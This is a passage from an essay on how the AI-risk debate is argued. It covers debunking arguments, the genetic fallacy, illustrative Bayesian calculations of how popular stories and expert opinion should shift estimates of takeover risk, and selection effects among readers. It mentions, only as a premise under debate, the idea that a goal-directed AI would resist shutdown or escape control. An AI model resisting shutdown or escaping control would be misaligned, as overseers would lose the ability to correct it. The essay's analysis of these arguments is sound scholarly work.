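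The criticism about consciousness damages the papers that rely on consciousness, but not the short argument for AI risk, because neither of its premises depends on awareness. The complaint about missing economics was fair in 2024, but two works published after the search cover the subject. *AI 2027* discusses chips and governments at length, and "Gradual Disempowerment" is largely about the economy. The search also excluded the forums where much of the field publishes, so it missed Christiano's essay, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critics seem to publish elsewhere too. The 81 papers are therefore a poor sample of either side.

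Unstated assumptions are also common in discussions of AI generally. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse guests' arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. They extracted 1,943 conclusions, both hopeful and gloomy. For 76% of these, the argument needed at least one premise that the speaker never stated. An unexamined assumption may well be wrong, but finding one doesn't distinguish believers from sceptics.

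### When an origin matters

People commit the *genetic fallacy* when they accept or reject a claim only because of where it came from. Suppose a woman has a mole checked because an astrologer recommended it in her horoscope. The horoscope gave her no reason to worry, but if the biopsy finds cancer, it would be absurd for her to refuse treatment because an astrologer suggested the checkup.

Grba also discusses a racist email that Bostrom sent to a mailing list in 1996. Bostrom apologized in 2023, but Grba finds the apology inadequate. The email is a good reason to examine closely what Bostrom writes about which future people would be best, but it has no bearing on whether a machine with a goal would resist a shutdown.

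But origins sometimes matter. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, imagines a reader who believes a book about events on a distant planet, then learns that the author wrote it as fiction and knew nothing about any such planet. The reader should stop believing the book, because the author could have written the same words whatever was happening there.

Philosophers call an argument that challenges a belief on the basis of its origin a *debunking argument*. It combines a claim about what explains the belief with a claim that beliefs explained that way deserve less trust. Critics of AI risk mostly work on the first claim, by documenting the films and movements involved, and tend to take the second for granted. Korman points out that debunking a belief can't show that it is false, since a novelist's description of a distant planet could turn out to be accurate by luck.

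Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Debunking Debunking*, offer a precise test. A person's justification for a belief collapses when they learn that it is no more likely to hold if the belief is true than if it is false. If J is the justification and P is the belief, J supports P only if

p(J | P) > p(J | not P)

In one example, Carlos believes that Bob is a good student because Bob got an A in Alice's class, but then learns that Alice gives everyone an A. Bob would have got the same grade however bad he was, so the grade no longer supports the belief, though Bob may still be an excellent student.

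Another of their examples shows why a bad origin isn't enough to make a belief unjustified. A random cosmic event gives a child called Gabby the belief that ripe Gala apples are red, before she has seen or heard of one. The event also fixes the belief so firmly that no experience can change it. As an adult she sees plenty of red Gala apples, and later she finds out about the cosmic event. Bourget and Mendelovici argue that her belief is still justified, because seeing the apples supports it even though it didn't cause it.

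For some people who worry about AI, *Terminator 2* may have played the role of the cosmic event in Gabby's example. They could have seen the film at twelve, believed in killer machines ever since, and read good arguments at thirty. To debunk their belief, a critic would have to examine those arguments as well as the film. But Gabby would have gone on believing that the apples were red even if every apple she saw had been green. Someone with a belief like that can be right, but their confidence gives others no reason to share it, so other people would have to check the evidence themselves.

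The stories and the danger might also have a common cause. Korman describes replies to debunking arguments in which a single fact explains both why people believe something and why it is true. For example, feeding children keeps them alive, which might explain both why people evolved to think it good and why it is good. In the case of AI, the shared fact could be that more capable creatures often displace less capable ones, as people have displaced many animals. Butler drew a similar idea from Darwin in 1863. If this fact makes takeover stories easy to believe and makes a takeover possible, the stories are evidence of the danger, but only weak evidence, because audiences also like stories about monsters.

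In their argument about eugenics, Gebru and Torres explain where the goal of building AGI came from. A goal is neither true nor false, so the probability test doesn't apply to it. If people inherited this goal from an ugly tradition, it is sensible to ask who would benefit from it and who never had a say. But the goal's origin doesn't show whether the resulting machine would escape control. Anyone who thinks reckless ideologues are building AGI has, if anything, one more reason to worry about the result.

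### What popularity and dismissal are worth

Simple arithmetic shows how far this kind of evidence can move an estimate. The numbers in these examples are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real values.

Suppose someone starts with a 10% estimate that the risk of AI takeover is real. This is like picking one of 1,000 alarming possibilities, of which 100 are real. Suppose also that takeover stories would be popular with a probability of 0.9 if the risk were real and 0.8 if it weren't. Then 90 of the 100 real dangers have popular stories, and so do 720 of the 900 unreal ones. The chance that a danger with popular stories is real is

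90 / (90 + 720) = 90 / 810 ≈ 11%

The popularity of the stories therefore adds about one percentage point. skluug may be right that people write about AI turning on humanity because it might really do so, but this should hardly change anyone's estimate. Ball's cultural history should hardly change it either. If it showed that the stories would be just as popular either way, the estimate would only fall from 11% back to 10%. The original 10% was based on other reasons, which a critic would have to address separately.

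Unreal dangers presumably often produce popular stories, since films about zombies and alien invaders have been popular for decades. If the probability that an unreal danger produces a popular story were 0.2 instead of 0.8, popularity would be stronger evidence that a danger is real, and the estimate would rise to 33%.

An expert's opinion can be much stronger evidence. Suppose an expert would dismiss 90% of unreal risks and 30% of real ones. Out of the same 1,000 possibilities, the expert would dismiss 810 unreal risks and 30 real ones. If the expert dismisses a risk, our estimate of the probability that it is real should therefore fall to 30 / 840, or about 4%.

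Now suppose that experts fear for their reputations, and that this raises their probability of dismissing a real risk from 0.3 to 0.7. They now dismiss 70 real dangers along with the 810 unreal ones, so the estimate falls only to 70 / 880, or about 8%. The dismissal lowers the estimate by two points instead of six. Bourget and Mendelovici allow for such cases, since they think justification comes in degrees and people can lose part of it.

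If fear of ridicule silences correct and mistaken warnings at the same rate, warnings become rarer, but each remaining one is just as strong as evidence. Without that fear, the expert in the example takes 70 of the 100 real dangers seriously and 90 of the 900 unreal ones, so a warning raises the estimated chance that a danger is real to 70 / 160, or about 44%. If fear silences four out of every seven warnings of each kind, about 30 correct warnings and 39 mistaken ones remain, and the estimate after a warning is still about 44%.

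Whether experts judge independently also matters. If two experts without reputational worries each dismissed the risk after studying it separately, the estimate would fall to about 1%. If the second had simply trusted the first, it would stay at about 4%. Independence matters in the same way for warnings, including the signatures on the 2023 statement.

### Turning the test on each camp

Debunking arguments are easy to use against almost anyone. According to the paper *The Archimedean Urge*, philosophers have used them against both belief in God and naturalism, roughly the view that nature is all there is. In the AI debate, people on each side use them to explain why the other is wrong.

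Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sort doubts about AI risk "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". They hope to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later say they can't in good faith comment on whether a sceptic has an ulterior motive. Their survey is more useful where it answers the sceptics' arguments. For example, Andrew Ng joked that worrying about AI risk is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and they quote a better analogy in reply. People are already spending heavily on more capable AI, so the situation is more like moving everyone to Mars without planning what they will breathe.

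In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) explains why we shouldn't call opponents biased just because we think they are mistaken. A person might assume that their own view is correct, infer that anyone who disagrees is mistaken, and conclude that informed, intelligent opponents must be biased. This reasoning would let anyone dismiss every opponent, including those who know far more than they do. A critic who assumes that AI risk is a fantasy and then looks for the psychology behind it makes the same error.

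A better method is to find something that tends to distort people's judgement, then check that it applies to the person and that nothing counteracts it. Ballantyne borrows the example of a school music contest. You think Kirsten played much better than Aksel, and the man in the next seat thinks the opposite. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the performance. But if he also judges such contests professionally and has trained himself not to favour his own students, you should discount it less.

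By this standard, Jensen Huang's dismissal of the risk deserves much less weight, because his company sells the chips and he gave no premise that anyone could check. The signatures of AI company heads on the extinction statement also deserve much less weight, but Hinton's does not, because he had already left Google. LeCun gives reasons for denying that a machine would want to survive, so people can assess those reasons whatever they think of his motives.

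Belief within AI safety circles should be judged the same way. Members share friends, employers and reading lists, and many joined because they were already worried. Suppose a typical member would have a 95% chance of expressing concern if the risk were real and a 90% chance if it weren't. Hearing that member express concern would then raise an outsider's estimate that the risk is real from 10% to only 10.5%. A member who publicly doubts the standard case, as Ben Garfinkel did, gives outsiders more evidence. Richard Ngo's suspicion of arguments that change while the conclusion stays the same is a version of this test, though he also offered more innocent explanations.

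The discount applies to the members' agreement, not to everything they produce. If a worried researcher publishes the code for an experiment and a sceptic gets the same result, the researcher's expectations no longer matter much, though the worry may still have influenced the choice of experiment.

Another debunking argument is that people fear AI because they fear losing their place as the cleverest beings on Earth. Spiegel (2024) comes close to this in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, comparing the fear of AI with earlier fears of steam engines and nuclear energy. Spiegel thinks people project a dread of human obsolescence onto the technology. Physicists such as Stephen Hawking shared the concern about AI, and their standing made it look like a scientific question.

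Anxiety about status could make someone worry about AI whether or not it is dangerous, but it could just as easily make someone deny the danger. A professor who is proud of being clever, for example, may find it comforting to believe that no machine will ever really think. Because this anxiety could explain both reactions, it gives us no reason to discount one more than the other. The comparison with nuclear energy also weakens the case for dismissing the fear, because nuclear energy did produce weapons that could destroy cities.

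The theory would be easier to test if it predicted who worries. In Vael Gates's interviews, eminent researchers were somewhat more sympathetic to the risk arguments, but this could be because they feel most threatened or because they understand the technology better. Hinton's change of mind fits the theory poorly, since he had presumably cared about his intellectual standing for decades before a change in the models' performance alarmed him.

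Long interviews also give little support to the idea that ideology divides the two camps. Koçak and colleagues compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk on the podcast with 106 pessimistic ones. The speakers differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can currently do. They disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Debates about AI companions depended much more on values and on what counts as a real relationship.

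Koçak and colleagues caution that they studied the reasons people gave, which may not be their real motives. Someone motivated by ideology can also make forecasts, but if the stated disagreement is about forecasts and causes, evidence can help settle it even when nobody knows the speakers' motives.

### Who reads the long arguments

People who take AI risk seriously sometimes say that most people who study the arguments carefully end up accepting them. Even if this is true, it may reveal very little about the arguments, because people choose what to study.

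Suppose 1,000 people hear a two-minute summary of the case for AI takeover, and it persuades 100 of them. Sixty of those 100 then read *Superintelligence*, as do 9 of the other 900. Suppose too that the book changes nobody's mind. Then 60 of its 69 readers, or 87%, accept the argument. Someone who surveyed only the readers could easily conclude that the book was very convincing.

This can also explain why Severin Field found that people who know the technical vocabulary worry a little more. One way to avoid the problem is to assign readings at random. Field did this with short texts in a small, inconclusive experiment, but a few pages may have less effect than a whole book.

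Jurors face the same difficulty. Ballantyne credits a referee with the point that a wise juror knows each lawyer will look for experts who support the lawyer's side. Even if all of those experts are honest and competent, the juror has reason to discount what they say, because the lawyer didn't call the experts who disagree. In AI safety, a similar selection happens without anyone choosing the experts, because people who are unconvinced mostly leave the field on their own.

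Sceptics therefore publish less, at least in academic journals. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe that doubts about the risk are common in the media but that hardly any scholarly papers develop them rigorously. This fits what Bareis and colleagues found, and they blame the journal literature for ignoring counterarguments. Swoboda and colleagues decided to set out the counterarguments themselves.

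The "Distraction Argument" is that talk of extinction attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and so distracts from the harm AI already does. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that such talk caused the surge of investment. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused it and that faster development then made more people worry. The argument is also about the effects of believing in extinction risk, and the belief could have those effects even if it were true.

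They deserve credit for taking arguments made in newspapers seriously, but ideally sceptics would state their own case. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. They say they are reconstructing a line of thought and don't claim that any particular critic holds all of it. A sceptic might have chosen different premises.

Each side sees a skewed sample of the other's arguments, which makes its own position look stronger. Worried researchers see few rigorous replies and may conclude that none are possible, although the people best able to write them may not have wanted to spend a year on an idea they considered silly. Sceptics mostly see short versions of the arguments, in headlines and film references, and may conclude that there is nothing more to read. Matthew Barnett read the arguments closely and remained sceptical, so his view is better evidence than the views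 of a large number of people who gave up after the headline. The same is true of anyone who started out as a sceptic, read just as closely and became worried.
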